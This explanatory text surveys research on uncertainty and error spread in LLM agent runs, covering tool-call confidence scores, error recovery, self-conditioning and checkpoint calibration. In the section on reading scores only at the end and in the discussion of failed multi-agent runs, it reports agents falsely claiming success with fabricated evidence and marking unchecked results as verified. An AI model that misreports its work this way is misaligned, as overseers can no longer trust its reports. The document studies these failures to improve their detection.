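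For calculations in areas such as health and finance, the probing classifier correctly judged 86% of the tool calls by GPT-OSS-20B, 74% by Qwen-7B and 73% by Llama-3.1-8B. Repeating each request three times and comparing the resulting calls was more accurate, at 94% to 95%, but the classifier needs no additional calls.

Accuracy is a poor measure when errors are rare. For Qwen-7B, resampling was 94% accurate and raised almost no false alarms, yet it found only 45% of the wrong calls. These figures imply that about 11% of the calls were wrong, so a detector that never flags anything would be 89% accurate. If the probe was tested on the same calls, its 74% accuracy is below that baseline.

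### Comparing a call with its earlier drafts

*MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) instead extracts rough drafts of the output from the model's layers. A model normally computes its next-token scores from the last layer, but software can apply the same calculation to any layer. When asked which date is exactly one year after 15 October 2022, Llama-3-8B called a tool named add_date with the date 2022-10-15 and 365 days. The draft from layer 5 was gibberish. Layer 25 produced fragments that included "October" and "15", and layer 31, the second to last, produced most of the call.

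Subramani and colleagues suspected that a tool call is more trustworthy if it forms gradually across the model's layers than if it changes sharply in the last few. Their method, MICE, decodes a draft of the call from each layer and measures how similar it is to the final call. A classifier then uses these similarities and the product of the token probabilities to estimate the chance that the call is correct. They left formatting tokens out of the product because including them made it less accurate. Using the lowest probability instead of the product made little difference.

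The classifier was trained on 1,500 requests for 50 tools and tested on 750 more. The product alone was badly calibrated, with an error of 0.18 to 0.31 across three small Llama models. The most accurate version of the classifier had an error of 0.03 to 0.04. But simply recalibrating the product with bins of labelled examples worked almost as well, with an error of 0.04 to 0.05.

The difference appears when an agent has to decide which calls to make. Subramani and colleagues awarded 1 point for making a correct call, nothing for holding back, and a penalty of $c$ points for making a wrong one. If the chance of being correct is $p$, the call is worth making when $p - (1-p)c$ is positive, which means

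$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

A penalty of 9 points, as for a call that deletes files, requires a chance above 0.9. These are the average points per request for Llama-3-8B:

| Score | Penalty 1/9 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 0.35 | 0.02 | −0.32 |
| Product, recalibrated | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| MICE | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

With a high penalty, trusting the raw product scored much worse than never calling a tool. Recalibration avoided the loss, but only by withholding calls. MICE made a very small gain. The low-penalty figures imply that about 42% of the calls were correct, so a perfect detector would have scored about 0.42 points at any penalty.

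For a tool missing from the training data, MICE did no better than the recalibrated product, which was also the most important input to the classifier. The drafts therefore seem to help mainly with tools the classifier has seen. The results come from one dataset, and another language model generated its reference answers. A call counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so a valid call with the same request written differently was marked wrong.

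### Correct calls that return false data

All these scores describe what the model writes. Suppose the agent does ask for the 2024 accounts, with near certainty on every token, and the database lists revenue of 310 million euros. The amount is actually in Danish kroner, but someone entered the wrong currency. No probe on the call could have detected this error, because the model computed the call's hidden states before the database answered.

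Oh and colleagues' formula for the uncertainty of a run has a separate term for this. For each turn $i$, it adds the uncertainty of the action $A_i$ to that of the observation $O_i$ that comes back:

$$U(\text{run}) = U(\text{task}) + \sum_{i} \bigl[\,U(A_i \mid \text{history}) + U(O_i \mid A_i, \text{environment})\,\bigr]$$

Token probabilities cover only the first term in the brackets, which is also the only one Oh and colleagues measured in their tests. Even a perfect value for the second term would measure only how unpredictable the result is, not whether it is correct, since a database can predictably return the same wrong figure every time.

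The later tokens are unlikely to reveal the mistake either. When the agent copies "€310 million" into its report, the model will probably assign the figure a high probability, as with the wrong founding year from a web page. If the model had learned the correct revenue in training, the conflict might lower that probability, but it probably never learned the revenue of a company as obscure as Halden Pumps. Only a second source, such as the company's own annual report, would reveal the mistake.

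## How do errors spread through an agent's run?

An error spreads when later steps use its result, and the model often writes those later steps with high confidence. In failed runs, the decisive mistake often comes well before any visible sign of trouble, and the record of the run often contains evidence against it that no agent used. Agents also repair many of their mistakes, so an error by itself is a weak predictor of whether a run will fail.

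### One wrong figure

In the example tool call, the agent requested Halden Pumps' accounts for 2023 instead of 2024. Revenue was €260 million in 2023 and €310 million in 2024. The probabilities are invented and refer to the most important words in each step.

| Step | What the agent does | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Requests the accounts for 2023 | 0.45 |
| 7 | Reads "€260 million" and notes it as revenue for 2024 | 0.97 |
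| 15 | Divides it by 4,200 employees to get about €62,000 each | 0.99 |
| 21 | Compares it with €280 million in 2022 and finds a fall of 7% | 0.98 |
| 30 | Concludes in the report that the company is shrinking | 0.95 |

Revenue actually rose by 11% between 2022 and 2024. The calculations in steps 15 and 21 are correct for the figures in the agent's notes, so there was no reason for the model's token probabilities to be low there. The only low probability is at step 6, and the note from step 7 does not record which year the database returned.

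The effect of the error depends on the rest of the run. If the agent finds an article that puts revenue for 2024 above €300 million, it may request the right accounts and correct everything it derived from the wrong ones. If the client only wants a history of the company's products, the wrong figure stays in the notes and does no harm. Otherwise, the error makes the outcome wrong. The agent may also repair the error only partly, for example by correcting the revenue but leaving the €62,000 per employee in the report.

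### Where errors begin and when they show

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a job and exchange messages. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. The most common origins were wrong decisions despite adequate information (42%) and fabrications (26%), such as a made-up result for a lookup that no agent had performed.

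In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 runs they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, assigned to check a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents replanned or retried in 34 runs, but they never completely removed the wrong belief, so the same problem tended to return in another form.

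These figures come only from failed runs, so they leave out cases where an agent used the evidence and succeeded. Claude, Anthropic's model, did all the annotation, and Wang and colleagues have not yet compared its labels with human annotation of the same kind.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that includes successful runs. It covers 1,794 runs of coding agents built on seven models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude drafted the annotations, and two people checked each one. In the 1,184 failed runs, which had a median length of 27 steps, the agent made the decisive error at a median of about step 7, the run became unrecoverable at about step 12, and the first sign of the error appeared at about step 16. Wang and colleagues cite this as evidence that the first error comes early, but Zhao and colleagues recorded when the decisive error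 occurred, which need not be the first error.

In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without printing a message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built a whole website in the wrong folder before an error message appeared at step 23.

There is often little time to intervene. The median run became unrecoverable one step after the decisive error, although 239 runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps. "Unrecoverable" here means only that the agent never recovered, so outside help might still have saved some of these runs later.

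Visible error signals were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). Agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs but in only 37% of the failed ones. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because it includes responses throughout a successful run, but only those before recovery became impossible in a failed one.

Decisive errors come later in some kinds of work. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found them mostly in the middle or late parts of customer-service and programming runs, where agents first spend many steps gathering information. For research agents, whose work is closest to the company report, the timing varies with the system. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) reports that in systems from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to others came in the first third of the run. An open-source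 system had fewer such errors early in the run and made more than 40% of its errors in the last third.

### How often agents recover

Errors are common even in successful runs. In the study of coding agents, 71% of the successful runs recovered from at least one error, typically within five steps. Failed recovery attempts lasted a median of 12 steps.

*REFLECTPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) measured errors and recovery for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, before training it to recover better. The tasks were the multi-turn ones from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and the customer-service ones from τ²-bench. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged every step.

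| | BFCL | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one error | 79.4% | 96.0% |
| Wrong steps the agent later recovered from | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Runs with errors in which the agent corrected all of them | 18.0% | 3.4% |

Larger models recover more often. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that operated desktop programs and websites. The agents recovered from 725 of them, or 52%. The recovery rate was between 46% and 66% for three models on desktop tasks and 33% for GPT-5 on web tasks. The web records had no original screenshots, which may have hidden some recoveries.

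In one web task, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It recognized the problem one step later and eventually reopened the airline's website. But in 172 of the 725 recoveries, Duan and colleagues found no point where the agent recognized its mistake. For example, an agent may switch back and forth between two product pages and then choose the right product.

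The gap between 19% and 52% also reflects how the studies count errors. Duan and colleagues count several failed attempts at the same thing as one error, while Li and Cai count each wrong step. An agent that repeats a bad call ten times and never recovers therefore adds one unrepaired error to Duan and colleagues' total, but can add ten to Li and Cai's.

Qi and colleagues also counted errors that did no harm. They found 381 errors in 50 failed runs, or 7.6 per run, of which one in each run was decisive. Agents repaired 205 of the other 331 (62%), and 104 (31%) persisted to the end. Only 22 (7%) were neither repaired nor used again, such as a miscount of search results that did not affect any later decision. Counting the decisive errors as unrepaired lowers the share of repaired errors to 54%, close to Duan and colleagues' figure.

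### Does one error make the next more likely?

Errors may cluster in a run because the task is hard. To show that one error causes another, researchers have to change what the model has already written while keeping the task the same, or ask the model about the later error separately.

In an early experiment with the second approach, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, such as whether 9677 is prime. The models almost always answered "Yes" or "No" before any reasoning, then justified the answer. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 × 745 as its factors. When asked separately, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

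In separate sessions, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false justifications and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Every claim in this check was false, so a tendency to answer "no" would also have raised these figures. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the wrong answers. When GPT-4 still answered wrongly, about 95% of those answers contained a false claim that it rejected in a separate session.

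*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether a model makes more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones. The researchers gave the model a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up the word's number and added it to a running total. To test the effect of earlier mistakes, they replaced the model's previous answers with totals of their own, some of them wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

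The measure separates new errors from inherited ones. Suppose the total should be 45 but the model has written 40. If the next word is worth 7 and the model writes 47, the total is still wrong, but the step counts as correct because the model added 7.

Even with a perfect history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, although the largest models nearly avoided this decline. Wrong answers in the history reduced accuracy further, including in larger models, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier totals. An agent writing a company report can't ignore its earlier results in the same way.

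Reasoning models do suffer when the context contains a complete wrong solution. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 of them hard problems, either alone or with a wrong draft that the model was told to check first. These are the percentages of correct answers on two sets of competition mathematics:

| Model | AIME 2025, no draft | AIME 2025, wrong draft | HMMT 2025, no draft | HMMT 2025, wrong draft |
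|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 91.1 | 84.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 61.0 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 49.7 | 36.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 58.6 | 20.5 |

When shown a wrong draft, the open-weight models lost much more accuracy than the two commercial ones. The sets contained only 13 and 21 problems, so the smaller drops could be due to chance. GPT-5 lost almost nothing on the 2024 versions. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most tasks. On a number puzzle, their new solutions were also closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written without it.

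Qwen3 models resisted wrong totals but not wrong drafts. The totals were bare numbers that the models could ignore, but the prompt required them to read the reasoning in the drafts. An agent that revises its own report is in a similar position to the models given drafts.

High confidence before an error doesn't always protect a model from it. *Pigeonholing* (2026) had models attempt each problem 50 times, with and without wrong earlier turns in the conversation. Across problems, GPT-4.1's accuracy after two wrong turns had a correlation of only 0.13 with its accuracy without them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation was 0.73. So for a model like GPT-4.1, agreement among answers given without earlier mistakes is a poor guide to how it will answer once the context contains one.

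The evidence from real agent tasks is less direct. Sinha and colleagues searched annotated failures on three agent benchmarks for repeated mistakes and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. But an agent may repeat a mistake because it still lacks the knowledge to avoid it, whether or not the mistake is in its context. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines a simple form of the problem, in which agents built on small models repeat a tool call they have just seen fail.

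An agent's errors can also persist outside its context. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Deleting the mistake from the agent's history would not restore the account's name. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) finds that deleting an error from the history can do harm if its consequences remain.

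Researchers can study errors that tools return to the agent by changing a call after the model has written it. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a test that replaces one argument with a wrong but valid value, for example by moving a date by 180 days, which is nearly the same mistake as in the Halden Pumps run. The agent then has to notice that the result doesn't match its request. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that later tool results may reveal the truth in time, too late or never, so two agents that fail in the same way may have had very different chances to recover.

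### Finding the decisive step

Qi and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting the agent's action at that step would have made the run succeed, assuming that everything before it stayed the same and the agent did the rest correctly. The earliest decisive error is the critical error. Annotators judge this by reading the run and don't rerun it with the correction.

The method that Qi and colleagues propose, TrajDebug, uses a language model in three stages:

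1. **Find contradictions.** For each step, the model looks for a statement or action that conflicts with the task, the history or the step itself. It must quote both sides of the conflict.
2. **Follow each error.** It groups conflicts with the same source and checks whether the agent resolved them. It keeps errors that affected the final result, did irreversible damage or used up more than half of the run.
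3. **Choose the cause.** It compares the remaining errors and picks the one that best explains the failure.

In one run, a customer wanted to change a flight reservation and spend at most $200. The airline required the same cabin class for all flights in a reservation. At step 13, the agent left out a $30 insurance fee, which distorted its later estimates but did not by itself prevent success. At step 25, it offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, which broke the cabin rule. The system charged for two upgraded flights, the payment failed, and the agent tried other ways to pay before handing the customer to a human. TrajDebug and the human annotators both traced the failure to step 25. The failed payments came later and happened only because the agent was trying to carry out an impossible plan.

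Averaged over seven sets of runs, TrajDebug found the exact step 34% of the time. The best result from asking a model directly was 31%, and asking Qwen3-235B, the model TrajDebug uses, gave 26%. On programming runs, which averaged 120 steps, TrajDebug's accuracy was 24%.

Finding the first wrong step is a different task, because the first error may be harmless or later repaired. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had two experts label each of 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as helpful, neutral or wrong. The best of 20 models identified the first wrong step, or correctly flagged nothing when there were no errors, in 65.8% of runs.

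The benchmark also counts every step that depends on a wrong step as wrong, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. For example, dividing €260 million by 4,200 employees counts as a wrong step, although the division is correct. Sinha and colleagues would count it as right, so a score that rates the division as safe would be correct under their labels but wrong under the benchmark's. Results based on the two kinds of label are therefore not comparable.

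### How reliable the labels are

Kappa measures agreement between annotators. It is 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree.

| What the annotators judged | Runs | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which step was critical | Customer service (τ²-bench) | 0.91 |
| Whether each step was helpful, neutral or wrong | AgentProcessBench | 0.77 |
| Which step was critical | Programming (SWE-Bench Pro) | 0.67 |
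| Whether a step was wrong | 50 failed runs of several kinds | 0.54 |
| What became of an error | The same 50 runs | 0.38 |

The labels behind the shares of repaired, persistent and harmless errors have the lowest value. Qi and colleagues say they kept a label only if all three annotators agreed, yet the counts cover all 331 errors. It is unclear how they settled the disagreements, so the shares are rough estimates.

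The value for programming runs is too favourable because Qi and colleagues dropped 24 of their 110 runs, in which no two annotators had chosen the same step. Pairs of annotators agreed on 67% of the remaining 86 runs, or 52% of the original 110. A detector is unlikely to match a label reliably when two trained people often choose different steps.

Annotators in both projects could also see suggestions from language models, which might have influenced them. The influence was probably small, because a separate group that labelled 100 of the *AgentProcessBench* runs without suggestions agreed with the original labels on 84% of the steps, while the original annotators agreed with each other on 89%. The suggestions for the programming runs matched the final label only 31% to 56% of the time, even though the models' input showed which tests failed.

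Some disagreement comes from the definition. In the Halden Pumps run, one annotator might choose step 6, where the agent requested the wrong year, and another might choose step 7, where it overlooked the year in the result. Wang and colleagues compared the origins they found with existing human labels for the decisive step in 88 runs. The origin was the labelled step in 40 runs, an earlier step in 37 and a later step in 11. When it was earlier, the wrong assumption was usually already in a plan or a list of facts, and the agent acted on it at the labelled step.

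Wang and colleagues also found a fault that neither kind of label captures. In 26 of 58 runs in a widely used test set, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The human labelers blamed one of the other agents for 21 of those 25 failures.

Labels for the type of failure have similar limits. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report a kappa of 0.61 between human annotators and 0.84 between humans and a judging model, based on 40 runs. The model reproduces the human labels well, but this agreement doesn't make those labels more reliable.

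### Scores read only at the end

A tool that scores only the tokens of the finished report gives the claim that Halden Pumps is shrinking a probability of 0.95. The score does not include the 0.45 from step 6, although that number is in the record of the run. Resampling the conclusion from the same notes would not expose the error either.

Agents are also most likely to falsely claim success at the end of a failed run. Zhao and colleagues found false claims of success, backed by made-up evidence, in 26% of the failed runs. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began when the run became unrecoverable or later. A confident closing message is therefore weak evidence that the job succeeded.

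A detector that found every error in the coding runs, with no false alarms, would still be a weak predictor of failure, because it would flag about 433 of the 610 successful runs as well as all 1,184 failed ones. Of the flagged runs, 73% would have failed, compared with 66% of all runs, and the AUROC would be about 0.65. To predict failure better, a score has to reflect whether the agent repaired the error and whether later work depends on it. Some methods try to do this by carrying uncertainty forward from step to step. In the Halden Pumps run, the uncertainty from step 6 would then apply to the revenue figure, and to everything calculated from it, until the agent checked the year.

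## Why can step scores not simply be multiplied?

The simplest way to score a whole run is to multiply the scores of its steps. If each of 50 steps succeeds with probability 0.99, this gives $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. The chance of success falls below one half after 69 steps at 0.99 per step, but only after 139 steps at 0.995. Sinha and colleagues point out that small gains in step accuracy can therefore let a model finish much longer tasks.

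Multiplying step scores assumes that steps are independent, so an error at one step doesn't affect the chance of an error at another. It also assumes that errors are never repaired, so one failed step ruins the run. Real agents violate both assumptions, since a wrong answer in the context can lead to others and agents repair many of their errors. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of work on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

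Even without repair, the product can be far off. If each of 50 steps fails in 1% of runs, the share of runs without an error can be anywhere from 50%, if no run contains two errors, to 99%, if all the errors fall in the same runs.

### Two steps that depend on each other

Lin and colleagues use a coin to show that multiplying calibrated step scores can give the wrong probability for a run. Suppose an agent takes two steps, and both succeed if a fair coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a score of 1/2 for each is calibrated. The product is 1/4, but the run succeeds with probability 1/2. If instead step 1 succeeds only on heads and step 2 only on tails, the scores are still calibrated and their product is still 1/4, but the run never succeeds.

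For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

$$P(\text{both}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2,$$

where $s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$ is the standard deviation of the outcome of step $i$.

If two steps are each correct with probability 0.9 and the correlation between them is 0.5, the probability that both are correct is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.855, while the product is 0.81. With more than two steps, the correlations between pairs are not enough to determine the probability that all steps are correct.

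### The exact rule

In this example, step 2 succeeds in 0.855 / 0.9 = 95% of the runs in which step 1 succeeded, but in only 45% of those in which step 1 failed. Step 2's overall rate of 0.9 is a weighted average of the two. The chance that both steps succeed depends on the 95% rather than this average, and equals 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

The same reasoning extends to any number of steps. The chance that the first three succeed is the chance that the first two do, multiplied by the chance that the third succeeds after two successes. With $Y_t = 1$ if step $t$ succeeds, a run of $T$ steps has

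$$P(\text{all succeed}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(Y_t = 1 \mid Y_1 = \dots = Y_{t-1} = 1).$$

Multiplying is fine however the steps depend on each other, but each factor has to be the step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded.

That chance is hard to estimate late in a run because few runs get there without an error. If 5% of the error-free runs fail at each step, only about 81 of 1,000 labelled runs are still error-free before step 50, and about four of those fail there. The estimated failure rate at step 50 would be uncertain by roughly five percentage points in either direction, which is as large as the rate itself. A monitor also can't tell whether a run in progress is error-free, because an earlier error may not be visible.

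Continuing the same partial run many times gives more data, and Subhnil and colleagues did this to find fatal steps. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) also does this for written reasoning. This is harder with agents, because a continuation that sends an email or deletes a file changes the environment for the next one.

### Does the risk of failure change during a run?

If an agent that has not yet failed is equally likely to fail at every moment, it has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. Ord (2025) proposed this model for METR's time horizons in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, with task length measured in human working time. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would then succeed on 25% of four-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be roughly 39 minutes, about a third of its 50% horizon.

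According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Ord concluded in 2026 that the risk instead falls as a task goes on. The paper proves that horizon curves can't show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. For example, suppose half the tasks have a success rate of 0.99 per step and the other half 0.90. On average, 63% of ten-step tasks and 47% of twenty-step tasks succeed. A constant risk would predict about 39% for twenty steps, the square of the ten-step rate. The later steps look safer, even though the risk is constant within every task, because the longer runs that succeed are mostly on easy tasks.

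Running each task several times can help separate the two explanations. In METR's data, Zhao found no evidence that the risk falls within tasks. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the repeated runs suggested that the risk rises. This result depends on assumptions that can't be tested with this data, and it could also mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people.

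### Dependence and overconfidence

If early errors make later ones more likely, a step's average success rate is lower than its success rate after an error-free start. Multiplying the averages therefore counts the effect of early errors more than once and underestimates the chance that a run has no errors. The same number of errors ruins fewer runs when the errors cluster than when they are spread evenly, even though people often use "compounding errors" to explain why long runs fail.

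*Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues the opposite, that positively correlated errors push success below the product, because correlation makes the number of errors per run more variable. But if the average number of errors stays the same, this extra variation can leave more runs without any error. For the two steps above, the paper's formula gives an upper limit of 0.78 on the chance that both succeed, but the true value is 0.855.

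Even weak dependence matters late in a run. Let $p_k$ be the average success rate of step $k$, $q_k$ its success rate after an error-free start, and $R_{k-1}$ the share of runs still free of errors before it. If $\rho_k$ is the correlation between succeeding at step $k$ and having made no error before, Lin and colleagues show that

$$q_k = p_k + \rho_k\, s_k \sqrt{\frac{1}{R_{k-1}} - 1},$$

where $s_k$ is again the standard deviation of the step's outcome.

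If steps succeed at an average rate of 0.95 and the correlation between them is 0.05, the success rate among runs with no errors so far is 0.954 when 90% of runs are still error-free and 0.983 when only 10% are.

In practice, people multiply an agent's confidence scores, not its true success rates. Overconfident scores push the product up, and this effect can be much larger than that of dependence. Lin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B answer chains of four unrelated questions and state its confidence in each answer. For arithmetic questions in a shared context, the figures were:

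| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Product of the stated confidences, on average | 0.84 |
| Product of the actual success rates | 0.37 |
| Share of chains with all four answers right | 0.42 |

Overconfidence raised the estimate by 0.47, while ignoring dependence lowered it by 0.05. The model was right about 78% of the time on single questions, so correcting the step scores would have removed most of the error. The evidence for dependence is weak here because the correlation between errors was 0.09, its interval barely excluded zero, and the other three conditions showed no clear correlation. The questions were also unrelated, so errors had little chance to spread from one to the next, whereas they can spread between the steps of an agent's run.

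### Dependence in household tasks

Lin and colleagues therefore measured dependence between steps in ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks in which each action changes what the agent can do next. Qwen3.5-9B made 512 runs of up to 50 steps each, and Llama-3.1-8B made 416. The benchmark's planner computes how many steps remain to the goal, so software can label every step exactly.

Each of the 134 games was repeated about three or four times, and runs of the same game were compared so that differences in difficulty between games would not look like dependence between steps. The table shows the correlation between succeeding at a step and having made no earlier error, for three definitions of success.

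| A step succeeds if | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't move the agent further from the goal | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| The action is allowed in the current situation | 0.178 | 0.267 |
| It brings the agent closer to the goal | 0.395 | 0.265 |

The intervals for the last two definitions exclude zero for both models. Under the first definition, almost every step succeeds, so there is little variation to measure.

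As expected, the product of the average success rates underestimated the share of runs without errors. For Qwen3.5-9B under the first definition, the product was 49% after 20 steps, while the actual share was 62%. After 50 steps, the product was 14% and the actual share was 27%. The shares seem to count only runs still in progress at that step, and they combine all the games, so some of the gap probably reflects differences in difficulty between games rather than errors that led to other errors.

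### Repairs and the definition of success

The discussion so far has assumed that a run succeeds exactly when all its steps do. This assumption can fail badly, as the ALFWorld runs show. By the first definition, 201 of Qwen3.5-9B's 512 runs contained a failed step, but about 20 of those still reached the goal. Of the 311 runs without a failed step, about 68 did not reach it. This definition counts a step as a success even if it brings the agent no closer to the goal, so an agent can use up its 50 steps without a failed step and still not reach the goal.

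Most runs failed even when the agent undid its error. In 60% of the runs with a failed step, the agent later got back to where it had been, measured by the remaining distance to the goal, but only 10% of these runs succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps used on the repair. Harder games could also explain part of it, because they lead to more errors and leave fewer steps to spare.

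In a large test on software tasks, the product of the subtask success rates was much lower than the actual success rate on long jobs. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 open-weight and commercial models jobs that involve many requests to web services. It tested the subtasks separately, then combined up to 20 of them into one long job. If the subtasks failed independently at their separate rates, the models would have completed 41% of the 20-part jobs. They completed 74%, not counting two families of jobs that contained many tasks no model could solve.

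Wan and colleagues give two possible reasons for the gap. First, a model that handles the early parts of a job tends to handle the later parts too, which is positive dependence. Second, the grader checks only the final result and the earlier results it depends on. The second reason probably matters a lot, because the median successful run made only 14 calls for a job with 20 nominal parts. The agents evidently skipped some of the work, so multiplying the success rates of all 20 parts lowers the estimate for steps they never needed to take. The gap is therefore good evidence against the simple product but doesn't show how strongly the errors depend on each other.

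A different definition of success makes the product exact even when agents repair errors. Lin and colleagues consider counting a step as successful if the run can still succeed after it. When an agent researching Halden Pumps requests the accounts for the wrong year, the step fails by the usual definition but succeeds by this one, as long as the agent could still notice and correct the mistake. Under this definition, a run fails exactly when some step makes success impossible.

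This definition also resolves the second coin example. If the coin lands heads, step 1 completes its own task, but step 2 is certain to fail, so step 1 no longer counts as a success. It doesn't count as a success on tails either, so its true success rate is 0 and a score of 1/2 is not calibrated. But nobody can observe the label during a run, and judging whether a run can still succeed is about as hard as predicting whether it will.

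*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) compares the agent's confidence at each step with the outcome of the whole run. It does not label individual steps, because long tasks often have many valid solutions, which can make it unclear whether a single step is right.

### Calibration at checkpoints

Lin and colleagues do the same with a measure called trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). At each checkpoint, for example after every step, the agent estimates the chance that the whole run will succeed. TC-ECE is the ordinary ECE of all these estimates, each labeled with the final outcome of its run. It requires no step labels and no assumption that errors are permanent.

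However, a single score for all checkpoints can hide errors that cancel out. Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several articles, in at most six steps each:

| Step | Runs that reached it | Mean stated chance of success | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 299 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
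| 5 | 29 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.45 | 0.13 |

The model was underconfident at the start of runs and overconfident at the end. These errors nearly cancel when averaged across all the checkpoints, giving a mean stated chance of success of 0.64 and a mean success rate of 0.63. The model's confidence fell after step 3, but more slowly than the success rate. Most runs that go well end after three steps, so a run that reaches step 5 or 6 is usually going badly.

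Recalibrating all the checkpoints together made the problem harder to see. It lowered the TC-ECE from 0.13 to 0.03, but the overconfidence at step 6 grew from 0.32 to 0.41. Lin and colleagues recommend reporting the difference between stated and actual success separately for each part of the run, with its sign. Late overconfidence appeared in all four of their experiments:

| Model and task | Early difference | Late difference |
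|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +0.30 | +0.83 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only commercial model among them, and its late figure comes from just 13 checkpoints. The ALFWorld figures are more reliable because many runs lasted 40 steps or more.

Confidence in single steps can also be too low. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B was underconfident in its actions at all 50 steps, by an average of 0.23 early in a run and 0.31 late. Multiplication makes this error worse too. At an average confidence of 0.74, the product after 20 steps is 0.002.

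### The step number as a baseline

Because late checkpoints mostly belong to failing runs, the step number alone predicts failure to some extent. Lin and colleagues used the step number as a baseline, fitted on other runs. The table shows AUROCs over all checkpoints, with the TC-ECE in brackets.

| Score | Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success | 0.59 (0.13) | 0.53 (0.21) | 0.29 (0.65) |
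| Product of step confidences | 0.63 (0.08) | 0.73 (0.19) | 0.66 (0.09) |
| Step number only | 0.56 (0.05) | 0.76 (0.02) | 0.77 (0.01) |

In ALFWorld, the stated chance of success was clearly worse than the step number for both models. Llama-3.1-8B tended to be more confident in runs that failed. Recalibration reduced its TC-ECE to almost zero, but only by giving nearly every checkpoint the same score. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B's stated chance ranked runs slightly better than the step number did, but the difference could be noise. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated chance did rank runs better, because its runs were so short that the step number contained almost no information.

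The product of step confidences does fairly well in ALFWorld, probably because it partly reflects the number of steps. Each step with a confidence below 1 lowers the product, so it tends to be small late in a run whether or not anything has gone wrong.

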